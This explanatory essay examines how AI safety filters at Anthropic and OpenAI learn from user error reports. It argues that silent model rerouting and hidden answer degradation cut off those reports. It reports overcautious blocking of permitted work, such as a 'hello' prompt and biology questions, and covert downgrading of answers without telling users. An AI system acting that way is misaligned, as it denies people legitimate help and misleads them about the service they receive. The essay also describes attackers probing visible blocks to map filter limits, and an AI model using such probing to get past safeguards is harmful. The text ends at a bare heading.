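# How hidden safety interventions cut off the error reports that correct a classifier

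## How a safety filter learns that it was wrong

Companies that sell access to AI models usually run a safety filter alongside the main model. The filter is a smaller, automated classifier that scores a request, or the model's answer to it, for risk and triggers an intervention when the score is above a threshold. The AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI use such filters partly to keep people from getting help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. The intervention can be a refusal, a switch to a weaker model, or an answer the service has deliberately made worse.

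All filters make mistakes. A biology student's homework question can score as high as a request for help with a weapon. The developer can correct only the mistakes it finds out about, and complaints from users are one way it finds out. A student who doesn't know that a filter affected the response won't know to report the mistake. How much this hurts the filter's accuracy depends on how else the developer can find mistakes.

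### Flags and errors

In a hypothetical example with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are prohibited. Its filter flags a request when it classifies the request as above the threshold. It flags 900 of the prohibited requests and 4,000 of the permitted ones.

| | Filter flags it | Filter lets it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
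| Permitted | 4,000 | 995,000 | 999,000 |
| Total | 4,900 | 995,100 | 1,000,000 |

The 4,000 permitted requests that the filter flags are its false positives. The 100 prohibited requests that it lets through are its misses, or false negatives. Precision is the share of flagged requests that really are prohibited, which here is 900 out of 4,900, or 18%. The filter catches 90% of the prohibited requests and flags only 0.4% of the permitted ones, but its precision is low because permitted requests outnumber prohibited ones by 999 to 1.

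Real filters often score exchanges in stages. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Anthropic built against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe, a very simple classifier that uses numbers the main model already computes, screens all traffic. It passes anything suspicious to a second stage, where the probe and a separate language model score the exchange together. Only the second stage can stop an answer, so the first stage can tolerate many false alarms. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 describes a similar two-stage design for cybersecurity requests.

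When Cunningham and colleagues ran their filter on real traffic without letting it act, it flagged 0.05%, compared with 0.38% for its predecessor. The invented filter flags slightly more than that predecessor, at 0.49%. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic opened to the public in June 2026, has much broader filters. Anthropic reported at launch that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions, though one session can hold many requests. None of these figures is a false-positive rate. A developer can count flags from its own logs, but it needs a person or a system to judge the cases to know how many flags were wrong.

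The filter's scores alone can't show how often it is wrong either, because they may be poorly calibrated. A filter is calibrated if its scores match the actual frequency of prohibited requests at each score, so that 80% of the requests it scores at 0.8 are prohibited. If the invented filter were calibrated, its 4,900 flagged requests would have an average score of about 0.18. If their average were 0.95 instead, a developer who trusted the scores would expect about 245 false positives when there were actually 4,000.

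Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, looked for this kind of overconfidence in nine open filters. They sorted each filter's verdicts into bins by stated confidence and compared that confidence with how often the verdicts were right:

ECE = Σ (|Bₘ| / N) × |accuracy(Bₘ) − confidence(Bₘ)|

Here Bₘ is one bin, N is the number of cases, and ECE stands for expected calibration error. The lowest average ECE was 14.4% for classifying requests and 11.4% for classifying answers, and Liu and colleagues regard anything above 10% as poor. Several filters gave most of their verdicts with more than 90% confidence. The newer filter introduced in *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) did better, averaging 8.75%. In the same tests, though, two of the filters that were best at separating safe from unsafe cases had less reliable confidence scores.

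The threshold is a separate choice, and raising it reduces false positives but lets more prohibited cases through. Researchers commonly leave it at 0.5. In tests for *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a benchmark covering Southeast Asian languages and cultures, two fine-tuned filters scored best with a threshold near 0.1 and got worse as it rose. The score combined precision with the share of prohibited cases caught.

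Anthropic accepts some false positives on purpose. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company sets its filters to trigger on some requests that it knows are probably harmless. The company calls this a safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. After researchers at Amazon found a way around the cybersecurity filter, Anthropic trained a new version that stops the technique in over 99% of cases, and accepted that this version would flag ordinary coding and debugging more often. A user's report about one of these deliberate false positives may not expose any fault in the scoring, but it does help the developer see how much harmless work the filter disrupts.

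### From a mistake to a repair

The correction loop runs like this:

1. The filter scores a request.
2. It compares the score with the threshold.
3. The service acts on the result.
4. Someone notices that the action was a mistake.
5. That person reports it.
6. A reviewer examines the case and labels it prohibited or permitted.
7. The developer changes the filter or moves the threshold.

Users of Fable 5 noticed and reported filter errors within days of its release. Mike Famulare, a research scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, filed a bug report saying that the filter switched him to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, on the first turn of essentially every session, including one in which he had typed only "hello!". The Register covered his report and others like it in *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*. Famulare called the switch silent, but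 he could name the event that the software had emitted, "model_refusal_fallback", which ties his complaint specifically to the filter.

OpenAI asks for the same sort of evidence. Its *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* lists what users should send to support when the service repeatedly blocks a clearly harmless request: the exact safety message, the model, the date and time, the request ID if they have one, and a short description of the task. A user who received no safety message cannot provide the first item on this list.

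A report may be wrong, because people also complain about correct decisions. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) cites European Commission figures showing that users contested roughly 165 million moderation decisions over two years through the complaint systems that online platforms run under European Union rules. The platforms reversed about 30% of those decisions, which gives close to 50 million admitted errors that can serve as labelled data. The other 70% were not reversed, so the loop needs a reviewer to separate real errors from mistaken complaints. A developer that treated every complaint as a false positive would teach its filter to let prohibited cases through.

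Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives a fairly full account of one repair. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Over several weeks, it rewrote the filter's "constitution", the written rules that separate blocked from allowed content, and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. It then produced new training data from the rules, retrained the filter, and checked that it still triggered on harmful and dual-use research questions. In Anthropic's own tests, the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model fell by about 85%. Anthropic asks users to keep sending feedback, but it knew before launch that the filter was too broad, and the steps it describes rely on experts and rewritten rules. User reports may have helped, but the repair could clearly have started without them.

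One repair does not last, because developers keep updating the model behind the filter. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then updated the language model without changing the probes or their thresholds. In the worst of 18 comparisons, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. In the invented service, a proportional increase would turn 4,000 false positives into about 60,000. The probes still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones almost exactly as well as before, so a developer who checked only the ranking would have missed the problem. The false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of nine comparisons in the study's first phase and in two of nine in the second.

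Shire and Kim also corrected the false-positive rate without asking users. They reset the threshold using a stored collection of harmless prompts, and the rate returned to its target in all nine first-phase comparisons. This works for errors that show up on the stored prompts, but if users start sending kinds of harmless requests that the collection lacks, the developer has to learn about those some other way.

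### What the user can observe

What the user can observe decides how much of the loop survives.

A visible block is any intervention that the service tells the user about, whether or not it refuses the request. When a filter flags a request to Fable 5 in one of Anthropic's apps, the system by default reruns the request on an Opus model, shows a notice, and labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes this process, points users to a "Send feedback" option, and says that reports of wrong blocks help the company narrow its filters. The companion page for newer models, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, says that "All fallbacks are transparent". In June 2026 OpenAI told users of its coding tool Codex that they would see "This content can't be shown" when a check failed,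 and that the option to retry with a faster model would not switch models silently.

A notice lets users report a filter's mistakes so that the filter can be corrected, but not everyone does. Some users never read the notice. Others cannot tell what triggered the filter, because Anthropic's filters also check files, search results and stored memory, so the trigger may be something the user never typed.

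Silent rerouting sends a flagged request to a different model without telling the user. This interrupts the feedback loop because users are unlikely to notice the switch. They get an answer, possibly a decent one, and would have to guess from its style or quality that another model wrote it. The few who do guess have no safety message to quote, and reviewers have more trouble matching their reports to a flag.

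With hidden quality reduction, the service keeps the same model but deliberately weakens its answer without telling the user. Some users will notice that the answer is bad, but models give bad answers for many reasons, so those who complain will blame the model. The developer may well receive the complaint, but nothing in it points to the filter, so the loop breaks at reporting. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Fable 5 at launch degraded its answers to prompts about building cutting-edge AI. Anthropic later reversed this, and flagged requests of that kind now fall back visibly to another model.

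The developer can log the flag in each of these cases. What it loses is the outside judgement that the flag was wrong.

### How many reports get through

The reporting rate is the share of false positives that reach the developer as an attributable complaint or appeal. For the invented service, suppose each of the 4,000 false positives affects a different user, and take the following percentages, which are also invented. With a visible block, 90% of these users see the notice, and 5% of those who do report the mistake. With silent rerouting, 2% suspect something, and 5% of those who do report it.

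| Intervention | Users who notice or suspect it | Reports | Reporting rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible block | 3,600 | 180 | 4.5% |
| Silent rerouting | 80 | 4 | 0.1% |
| Hidden quality reduction | None who can attribute it to the filter | 0 | 0% |

The 5% figure could easily be too high. The nearest evidence comes from ordinary feedback buttons. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a study of a coding assistant, users rated about 0.6% of turns and gave a rating in about 2% of conversations. Those figures include many answers that gave users no reason to click, and a person whose work has just stopped has a stronger motive. But people overlook even visible buttons. In *Constraining Participation* (2024), which surveyed ChatGPT users, the most common reason for not sending feedback, at 34.6%, was not knowing that the option existed.

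The ratio between the two interventions does not depend on the reporting rate. If only 1% of the people who noticed an intervention reported it, the visible block would yield 36 reports and silent rerouting about one (0.8), but the ratio would still be 45 to 1. It comes entirely from the assumption that 90% of people notice the block and 2% notice the rerouting, so that is the assumption to worry about. The comparison also assumes that people who merely suspect a switch report it as often as people who have read a notice, which probably makes silent rerouting look better than it is.

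The difference between 180 and 4 reports matters most for finding patterns. Suppose one fault, like the "hello" problem, causes a tenth of the false positives. With a visible block, the developer would expect about 18 similar reports, enough for a reviewer to spot the common cause, but with silent rerouting it would most likely receive none.

Someone whose prohibited request gets past the filter has no reason to report it, so the 100 misses produce essentially no complaints from the people who sent them, whichever intervention the service uses. User reports therefore correct a filter only by making it flag less.

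Hiding an intervention removes user reports almost by definition. How much this matters depends on whether anything else supplies the same information. Stored harmless prompts can catch a threshold that has drifted, experts can find rules that are too broad, and a developer can run random audits of flagged requests. Anthropic also keeps traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to identify false positives. Reviewers can recognise some errors from the records alone, such as a flagged "hello". A question about a toxin is harder to judge when the person asking is a hospital pharmacist, because the pharmacist may be the only one who can supply the fact that would settle the case.

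## Visible blocks: what users and attackers learn

A hospital pharmacist who asks about a toxin can explain why her question was legitimate only if she learns that a filter flagged it. Anthropic's apps would show her a notice and a label on the answer. Companies that build software on Anthropic's models get a more detailed record, and OpenAI's users see something different. How useful her error report can be depends on what she sees.

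### In Anthropic's apps

Suppose she puts the question to Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. If the biology filter flags it, a less capable model, Opus 5, answers instead. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a cybersecurity flag would send it to an older model, Opus 4.8. The conversation then stays on the weaker model until she switches back, so one false positive can affect many answers. Switching back may not help, because the filter also checks earlier messages, including the original question. Anthropic advises users in this position to edit the question before trying again.

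Opus 5.5, which Anthropic recommends for most everyday work, sends biology and cybersecurity flags to the same two models. It also falls back to its predecessor, Opus 5, on a small set of requests about developing the most advanced language models. If someone tries to extract the model's internal reasoning, the service blocks the request instead of sending it to another model. Opus 5 had no fallback for biology questions. Anthropic added one to Opus 5.5 because the newer model is more capable in biology, so a question that used to go through may trigger the filter after a user upgrades. Without a notice, that user could easily conclude that the new model was worse.

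Users can turn off the automatic switch to a weaker model. A flagged request then pauses the conversation, and the user either edits the message or sends it to the weaker model by hand. Anthropic leaves automatic switching on by default, which suits most people, who would rather have an answer than a pause. The default probably also reduces the number of error reports, because someone who gets a decent answer from Opus 5 has little reason to complain that Fable 5.2 should have written it.

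Editing has a similar effect. If the pharmacist rewords her question and it goes through, she gets the answer she needed, and Anthropic has a record of a flagged question followed by a similar one that passed. That pair might reveal a false positive or come from someone disguising a prohibited request, and the record alone may not be enough to tell which.

Anyone can use the "Send feedback" option, but the help pages invite reports when a block seems unrelated to any of the listed subjects or when legitimate work keeps triggering the filter. The pharmacist's first blocked question fits neither case, because toxicology is on the list and she has had only one block. Organisations can apply to verification programmes that give cybersecurity and life science teams looser filters. These programmes help the people whose work the filters obstruct most, but they may also reduce reports from the specialists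 best able to explain why a flag was wrong.

### In software built on the models

Other companies reach Anthropic's models through an API, an interface that lets their software send requests and receive answers automatically. Here a flagged request gets no second answer unless the customer has set up a fallback. The customer's software receives a response marked "refusal", usually with a category. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists five:

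| Category | Subject of the request | Anthropic charges for a block before any output |
|---|---|---|
| cyber | Malware, exploits and other cyber harm | No |
| bio | Biological harm, such as dangerous lab methods | Yes |
| frontier_llm | Development of competing AI models | Yes |
| reasoning_extraction | Copying out the model's internal reasoning | Yes |
| general_harms | Other prohibited uses | No |

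The documentation warns that harmless work can trigger four of these five categories, all except reasoning_extraction. For reasoning_extraction blocks, it advises customers to change the prompt and, if the block persists, to contact support with the request's ID number. A refusal that fits none of the five has an empty category. The main model can also decline a request without any filter, and both kinds of refusal carry the same marker. Anthropic's billing guide tells customers to check the category to find out which filter acted, so an empty category may leave them unsure whether one did.

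Each categorised refusal also comes with a short explanation. The sample in the documentation reads "This request was declined because it could enable cyber harm", which adds almost nothing to the category. A customer can see what kind of danger the filter detected but not which sentence or file triggered it.

If the customer sets up a fallback, the response names the model that answered and contains a marker where one model took over from the other. For about an hour afterwards, the service may send later messages in the same conversation directly to the fallback model. Those responses have no marker because no filter stopped them. The usage record and the model name still show the switch, but software that counts only markers will undercount the answers that a false positive affected.

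All this information goes to the customer. A pharmacist using a hospital program built on the API sees a notice only if the program's developer chose to display one. If the developer turns on the fallback and displays nothing, everyone who uses the program is rerouted silently, even though Anthropic made the block visible to the developer. Anthropic may still learn which of their requests were flagged by mistake, but only if the developer notices and reports them.

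The notices in Anthropic's own products have not always been easy to find either. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, the coding tool Claude Code recorded each switch in a separate log event, not in the answer text, as DeepLearning.AI reported in *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. This probably explains how Mike Famulare could call the switch silent and still quote the event's name.

### OpenAI's checks

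OpenAI's notice can appear before it decides whether to withhold an answer. Some requests about biology or cybersecurity go through an additional automated check, which can delay the answer. If the check finds the answer safe, the answer continues. Otherwise, the product may withhold it. OpenAI tells users that the notice doesn't by itself mean they have broken its rules. Users can therefore learn of a check even when it finds the answer safe, whereas Anthropic's notices appear only after a flag has changed something.

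If an allowed request fails the check, OpenAI suggests narrowing its scope and leaving out exploit details or laboratory procedures that the task doesn't need. It adds that rewording a request does not change whether it is allowed. Users who think the check was wrong can press the thumbs-down button, but people also press it when an answer is boring or incorrect, so a click alone doesn't show that the user thinks the filter made a mistake. A report to customer support with the exact message and the time is much better evidence, but OpenAI suggests this route for clearly harmless or authorised requests that the service blocks repeatedly.

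OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* explains that the company monitors customers' traffic to its most capable cybersecurity models and may suspend access when suspicious activity passes a threshold. Requests then return the error code "cyber_policy". The request that returns the error may not have caused it, because the decision can rest on earlier traffic. If a customer hasn't given each of its users a separate identifier, OpenAI may suspend the whole organisation. Customers whose data OpenAI does not retain can also get the error on individual suspicious requests.

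OpenAI acknowledges on the same page that these systems are "still being calibrated" and may flag legitimate security research. Customers who want access back before a seven-day suspension ends can appeal through support. A suspended company has a much stronger motive to complain than someone who received a slightly weaker answer. But a wrongly suspended customer who can manage without the model for a week may wait instead of appealing, and OpenAI then doesn't learn of the mistake.

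### What evaluators can measure

Visible blocks also help people who test models. Terminal-Bench 2.1 is a set of 89 coding tasks that a model carries out by typing commands. Anthropic's (2026) system card for Fable 5 compares it with Mythos 5, the same model without the extra safeguards. Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%. In 20.9% of Fable 5's trials, a filter intervened and Opus 4.8 finished the task. Opus 4.8 scored 82.7% when it did all the tasks itself.

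An evaluator who knew only the two main scores would have trouble interpreting the gap of 3.7 points. Two runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the same configuration, one by the benchmark's maintainer and one by Anthropic, differed by two points for no obvious reason. The fallback share makes a rough estimate possible. If Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did equally well in the trials without a fallback, the whole loss fell on the other 20.9%:

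3.7 / 0.209 ≈ 17.7 points

On that assumption, the filters lowered the success rate by about 18 percentage points in the trials they interrupted. The estimate is shaky, because two points of random variation in the gap would change it by almost ten points. But it suggests that even when the average difference is small, users whose work triggers the filter can have a large loss.

The gap between Fable and Mythos varies in later models. Anthropic reported scores of 55.8% for Fable 5.1 and 60.9% for Mythos 5.1 on the harder Terminal-Bench 4.0. On a scientific version of the benchmark, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, a difference small enough to be chance. Because the tests differ, comparing these gaps can't establish whether the filters became less disruptive between September and November.

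Independent evaluators measured the effects of Fable 5's visible refusals in more detail. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI published two sets of scores, one that included Opus 4.8's answers to the refused questions and one that counted every refusal as a failure. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the scores were 93.18% and 55.56% respectively. Opus 4.8 had therefore correctly answered more than a third of the questions. Another tester, Artificial Analysis, recorded fallbacks on roughly 8% of the tasks in its main index, mostly science questions.

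Exam questions of this kind are almost certainly harmless, so most of the flags on GPQA Diamond were probably false positives, including some that Anthropic had deliberately accepted. Vals AI found them without anyone having to complain. Anyone with a collection of harmless questions can run the same test, as long as the service shows when the filter acts.

### Do the reports change the filter?

*Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, an Interconnects newsletter article from the launch period, said that examples of Fable 5's cybersecurity and biology filters triggering were already spreading online. The update that cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests came two months later. The timing is consistent with users' complaints having helped, but Anthropic credits rewritten rules, expert comments and retraining.

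The 85% figure also counts correct flags together with false positives. For example, 100 biology fallbacks before the update would become 15 after it. If five of the original 100 were correct and the new filter still catches all five prohibited requests, false positives fall from 95 to 10 and precision rises from 5% to 33%. If it catches only three of the five, false positives fall to 12, precision rises to 20%, and no user will report the two new misses. Anthropic checked that the new filter would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use requests, but the announcement gives no miss rate, so outsiders cannot tell which case is closer to the truth.

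Anthropic evidently measures false positives somehow. As of September 2026, it charges for blocked requests in three categories because its false-positive rates are lowest there. Biology is one of these categories, only a month after the update. The company does not publish the rates or the method, so it is unclear how much the method relies on user reports, if at all.

The claim that user reports help to improve the filters is plausible but unquantified. The announcement and the help pages from Anthropic and OpenAI do not give the number of reports that either company received, the share it upheld or the share it used in training. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* reports that Anthropic did not immediately respond when asked to quantify the refusals. Large online platforms already publish counts of appeals and reversals in Europe. An AI company could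 help to settle the question by doing the same and adding how many of its new training examples began as user complaints.

### Notices without reasons

A user can know that a filter acted and still have nothing useful to report, as two threads on OpenAI's developer forum illustrate. In both, users describe their own experiences, which nobody outside OpenAI can check against the company's records.

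*Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, by sergeykomlev, describes a user who was building a tool that let a business's customers export their own account records. OpenAI's coding tool Codex wrote the code without objection, but the user received a warning about "Cyber Abuse" roughly a day later. The user appealed and described the whole project. OpenAI upheld the warning without identifying the prompt, the section of the rules or the behaviour to avoid. Support answered later messages only by saying that the first decision was final.

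In the other thread, *My Pro 5x Account Received a False "Cyber Abuse" Warning Email*, horiyuko157 describes getting a similar warning after ordinary work on web pages. The user asked which activity had caused it and complained that the review seemed automated, because "your agent just said 'No'". Someone signing as "Mark G." replied, guessing that an HTML editor the user had built might have resembled misuse. The reply added that only a manual review could confirm the cause, and that details of the detection might not be available even then.

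Either warning may have been correct. Two complaints also don't show how common the problem is, because people who receive a clear explanation have less reason to post about it. The threads do illustrate how a report becomes less useful. A user may send hundreds of prompts in a day of programming. OpenAI can look up the one that triggered the warning, but the user, who knows what the code was for, has to defend the entire day's work. The fact OpenAI needs may be that the exported accounts belonged to the user's own customers, but the user may never learn that this was in doubt.

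A rejected appeal can also do more damage than no appeal. If the reviewer wrongly upholds a false positive and the company trains the filter on the result, what looks like human confirmation reinforces the filter's mistake. A reviewer who could ask the user one specific question would make this error less often. The user would also have more reason to report the next mistake, which they seem unlikely to do after an unexplained refusal.

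Anthropic's notices avoid part of this problem because they appear immediately, next to the request that triggered them, and the API response usually includes a category. But they don't show which words or file caused the block. Evaluators reported that, on the benchmark Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5's safeguards flagged science questions as "cybersecurity or biology", a description too broad to help users much in deciding what to dispute.

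### What attackers learn

A company has a reason to keep its explanations short. An attacker also learns from every visible block that a particular request was not allowed. One block reveals little, but an attacker who collects many can work out roughly where the limit is and then ask for as much as possible without being blocked. More detailed notices reduce the number of attempts this takes.

Anthropic raised this problem in June 2026, when it apologised for concealing one of its safeguards and made it visible. In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison quoted, the company said that visible safeguards have to be robust because people can probe them. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while Anthropic refined its filters against new threats. Making safeguards visible may therefore cause more honest users' requests to be blocked.

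In the previous section's invented service, the filter flags 900 prohibited requests and 4,000 permitted ones, and the permitted ones lead to 180 reports. The service sends five notices to people with prohibited requests for every report it receives. If reports were the only benefit of the notices, sending them might not be worthwhile, especially since a single persistent attacker can learn from every notice they receive, while most honest users report nothing.

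But 3,600 honest users also learn that a filter affected their request. Whether or not they report anything, they can reword the request, go to another service or treat the weaker answer with more caution. They lose all of these options if the intervention is hidden, because ordinary users assume that the service is working normally. Determined attackers, the intended targets of concealment, lose less because they expect interference and have a strong motive to check whether an answer is any good.

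Anthropic's safety margin also puts the filter's boundary some distance inside harmless territory, so an attacker who finds that boundary has not found where dangerous material begins, and a request that only just passes should usually still be harmless. The margin causes false positives, but their number can fall as the filter improves. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wider cybersecurity margin because the model was more capable, and still reported fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. It also reported no evidence of a critical way around the new model's filters, which is mildly reassuring, though some successful attacks may have gone unnoticed.

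Developers can make probing harder without removing the notice. Anthropic says it charges for some blocked requests to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. Fable 5.1 costs $10 per million input tokens, the units of text that the model reads, so a blocked 400-token question costs less than half a cent and ten thousand of them cost $40. An honest biologist whose question triggers the filter by mistake pays the same rate. Limits on whole accounts probably matter more, because probing leaves a pattern across many requests. OpenAI's thresholds work on such patterns, and Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* lists abuse spread over multiple requests among the reasons Anthropic retains traffic for 30 days.

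Friendly testers also need to be told when a filter blocks a request. A company has to recruit people to look for misses because nobody who benefits from a miss will report it. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic planned a programme for reporting ways around Fable 5's cybersecurity filter on HackerOne, a service through which security researchers report flaws. If interventions are hidden, a researcher who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the filter worked or the model failed, and may report a successful intervention as a miss or overlook a real miss.

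On balance, these arguments favour telling users that a filter acted and roughly why, while watching for accounts that are blocked unusually often. The case for concealment is strongest when an attacker can't tell a good answer from a bad one without a long and expensive test. This happens more often in biology than in programming, where bad code tends to fail quickly. Yet Anthropic makes the switch to a weaker model visible in biology too. Most of the protection comes from withholding the stronger model's help, and hiding the switch would only leave attackers unsure whether it had happened.

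## Silent rerouting to a weaker model

A service can also switch models without changing anything on the user's screen. OpenAI did this in ChatGPT in September 2025, with emotional messages, and in its coding tool Codex in February 2026, with requests that a filter had linked to hacking. OpenAI had announced both policies in general terms, but it didn't tell users when it rerouted one of their messages, and they worked it out from technical data that few people look at.

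### What the user and the developer see

When a filter flags a message, another model's answer appears in the usual place, and the menu still shows the model the user chose.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the filter behind the Codex case. A fast classifier first flags content about cybersecurity, with a threshold low enough to catch at least 90% of it. A slower language model then sorts the flagged content by risk. Based on the results, the system can route traffic to a less capable model. It also adds the results to a record of each account's behaviour, which can lead to a warning or a ban.

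A user might notice slower answers, but services slow down for many reasons. On the day GPT-5.3-Codex came out, a programmer complained in the OpenAI forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* that it was about three times slower than the previous version, and wondered whether too many people were using it. Heavy use may well be the explanation, but the complaint doesn't include anything that would help OpenAI tell an overloaded server from a mistaken flag.

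A change of style can also have more than one cause. ChatGPT already chose between models for reasons unrelated to safety, and Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes users complaining about this "invisible model picker" when GPT-5 launched in August 2025. A user who correctly sensed that a different model was answering could still have been wrong about which system made the switch.

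How much weaker the replacement model is depends on the task. In OpenAI's simulated network attacks, GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 80% of the scenarios and GPT-5.2 Thinking in 47%. The two performed about equally well on a test of ordinary programming, in which they reproduced changes to a large internal codebase. A developer whose harmless web page triggered the filter might therefore get nearly as good an answer from GPT-5.2 and never suspect a switch. The most clear-cut false positives may be the hardest for users to notice. However, one benchmark is weak evidence. In *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, an April 2026 guide for developers, Vaughan calls GPT-5.2 meaningfully weaker at coding and says it refuses more security-related work.

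OpenAI can see more than the user because its records show which model answered. It could match a complaint about a slow or clumsy answer to a flag, if someone thought to check. It could also compare how often people click thumbs-down on rerouted and ordinary answers. But a higher rate for rerouted answers would show only that people disliked the weaker model's answers, not that the flags were wrong, since a hacker whom the filter had correctly flagged would dislike them too.

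### Emotional messages in ChatGPT

In late September 2025, people who had chosen GPT-4o in ChatGPT began to report that another model was answering some of their messages. Many of them knew GPT-4o's style very well, and some users had become strongly attached to ChatGPT, which OpenAI had designed to be a warm conversational partner. OpenAI also had a serious reason to be careful. According to The Decoder, it had withdrawn an update from that spring that made GPT-4o flatter users and affirm destructive emotions, including suicidal ones.

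OpenAI announced on 2 September that it would route conversations showing "acute distress" to different models. On 27 September a user posted evidence on X that ChatGPT was diverting much more ordinary messages. *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* (Lex, 2025), published the next day, examined 48 exchanges. The technical data attached to some of the answers contained the model name "gpt-5-chat-safety", which OpenAI had not documented, and a field showing that an automatic switcher had acted.

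Two of Lex's prompts asked for nearly the same thing. GPT-5 responded to the prompt "Distil that last reply for me," but the safety model responded to "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me," which used Lex's name for the chatbot. Lex concluded that any emotional or personal wording triggered the switch, and called the evidence irrefutable.

The evidence supports the narrower claim that a different model answered some harmless messages, if the records are genuine. The Decoder reports that other users found the same thing. But 48 exchanges from one person, who was deliberately testing a chatbot with a persona, can't establish the rule for everyone. The two prompts also came at different points in a conversation, so earlier messages may have affected the result. Lex's tests used GPT-5, so they don't show how often the router moved people off GPT-4o.

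Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed on 28 September that OpenAI was testing a safety router. He said the router switched models for individual messages when conversations turned to sensitive or emotional topics, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. His statement is much stronger evidence that the router existed than anything users had collected.

But asking ChatGPT is a poor substitute for a notice, because the user has to suspect a switch first. The router also works message by message, so the original model may answer "Which model are you?" and correctly name itself, even though another model wrote the previous reply. The question might even cause a switch, since Lex found that some questions about the chatbot's own nature did.

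Turley's description also makes it harder to say what counts as an error. None of these messages was prohibited, and the filter was meant to catch messages that OpenAI wanted a stricter model to handle, so a false positive was a message that didn't need one. Flagging "That's amazing, Nexus" was plainly a mistake if the rule was "acute distress", but OpenAI could say that the router had worked as intended if the rule was "sensitive or emotional topics". Even a user with all the technical data could not have known which rule to cite in a complaint.

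One reasonable argument for discretion is that someone in a crisis may not want to read that a filter has classified them as distressed, and a badly worded notice could end the conversation. A small label naming the model that answered would avoid most of this problem. It would not explain the switch, but it would let a user connect a strange reply to a change of model without inspecting technical data.

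### Cybersecurity requests in Codex

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as highly capable in cybersecurity. OpenAI disclosed in the system card that it would route "some high-risk traffic to a less capable model". OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), published the same day, warned that the safeguards might affect legitimate developers while the company calibrated its classifiers. It offered identity checks to people who needed the model for security work.

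OpenAI expected many false positives. On a set of difficult test cases, the second stage of the filter had a precision of 37.1% for users' prompts and 24.1% for the model's answers, so about 63 of every 100 flags on prompts and 76 of every 100 flags on answers were wrong. OpenAI built the set from borderline cases and from attacks that had fooled an earlier version, so these figures don't give the precision on normal traffic. The company said it accepted lower precision to catch more dangerous requests. Even so, the filter missed 22.2% of the test prompts it should have flagged.

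In a Hacker News post, *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a user reported that after they had worked with Codex since the morning, it suddenly became much slower in the afternoon and felt very different. The user turned on detailed logging and found an entry from 12 February that listed the responding model as "gpt-5.2-2025-12-11". A later comment in the thread, apparently from the same person, says the problem came back even after an identity check.

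The log entry, if genuine, is strong evidence that GPT-5.2 answered, but it doesn't include a reason. The user inferred from other people's posts that the cybersecurity filter was responsible. This fits OpenAI's stated policy, but we can't tell from the policy whether this flag was wrong, and the user didn't describe the code they were working on in the post.

In another Hacker News thread, started by usefulposter, a commenter called connorshinn gave a fuller explanation, writing that a bug had caused OpenAI to flag some users for cyber abuse by mistake and that it appeared to be fixed. connorshinn didn't say how many people were affected or how OpenAI found the bug. OpenAI may have learned of it from users' complaints or from a sudden rise in flags in its own records. The difference matters because a company that watches its flag counts can catch a sudden fault without hearing from anyone.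 It would be less likely to catch a filter that had been too broad from its first day, since the count would never jump.

In the OpenAI forum thread, a user quoted the company as planning notices in all its Codex products "to make users aware that they are being rerouted". The first came in version 0.102.0 of the Codex command-line program, where OpenAI added a warning for safety-check downgrades and a signal that other programs could use to show that the model had been switched. GitClear's *Codex* (2026), a record of the program's releases, dates the later version 0.104.0 to 18 February, so the warning arrived by then, within two weeks of the model's launch.

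The fix was technically simple because the user's computer was already receiving the necessary information. In mid-February, OpenAI (2026) changed the code so that the program reads the model name in the response header, the technical data that precedes the answer, to detect a downgrade. Before the warning existed, users had to look for that name themselves. Codex's telemetry export, which a company could use to audit its employees' sessions, is also off by default, according to OpenAI's *Codex* documentation.

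The same release added "over-refusal / safety check" to the feedback options. This probably did more to improve the filter than the warning alone could have, because OpenAI can see that a report under that heading is about the filter. Previously, the same person might have reported only that Codex was slow.

### After the warning

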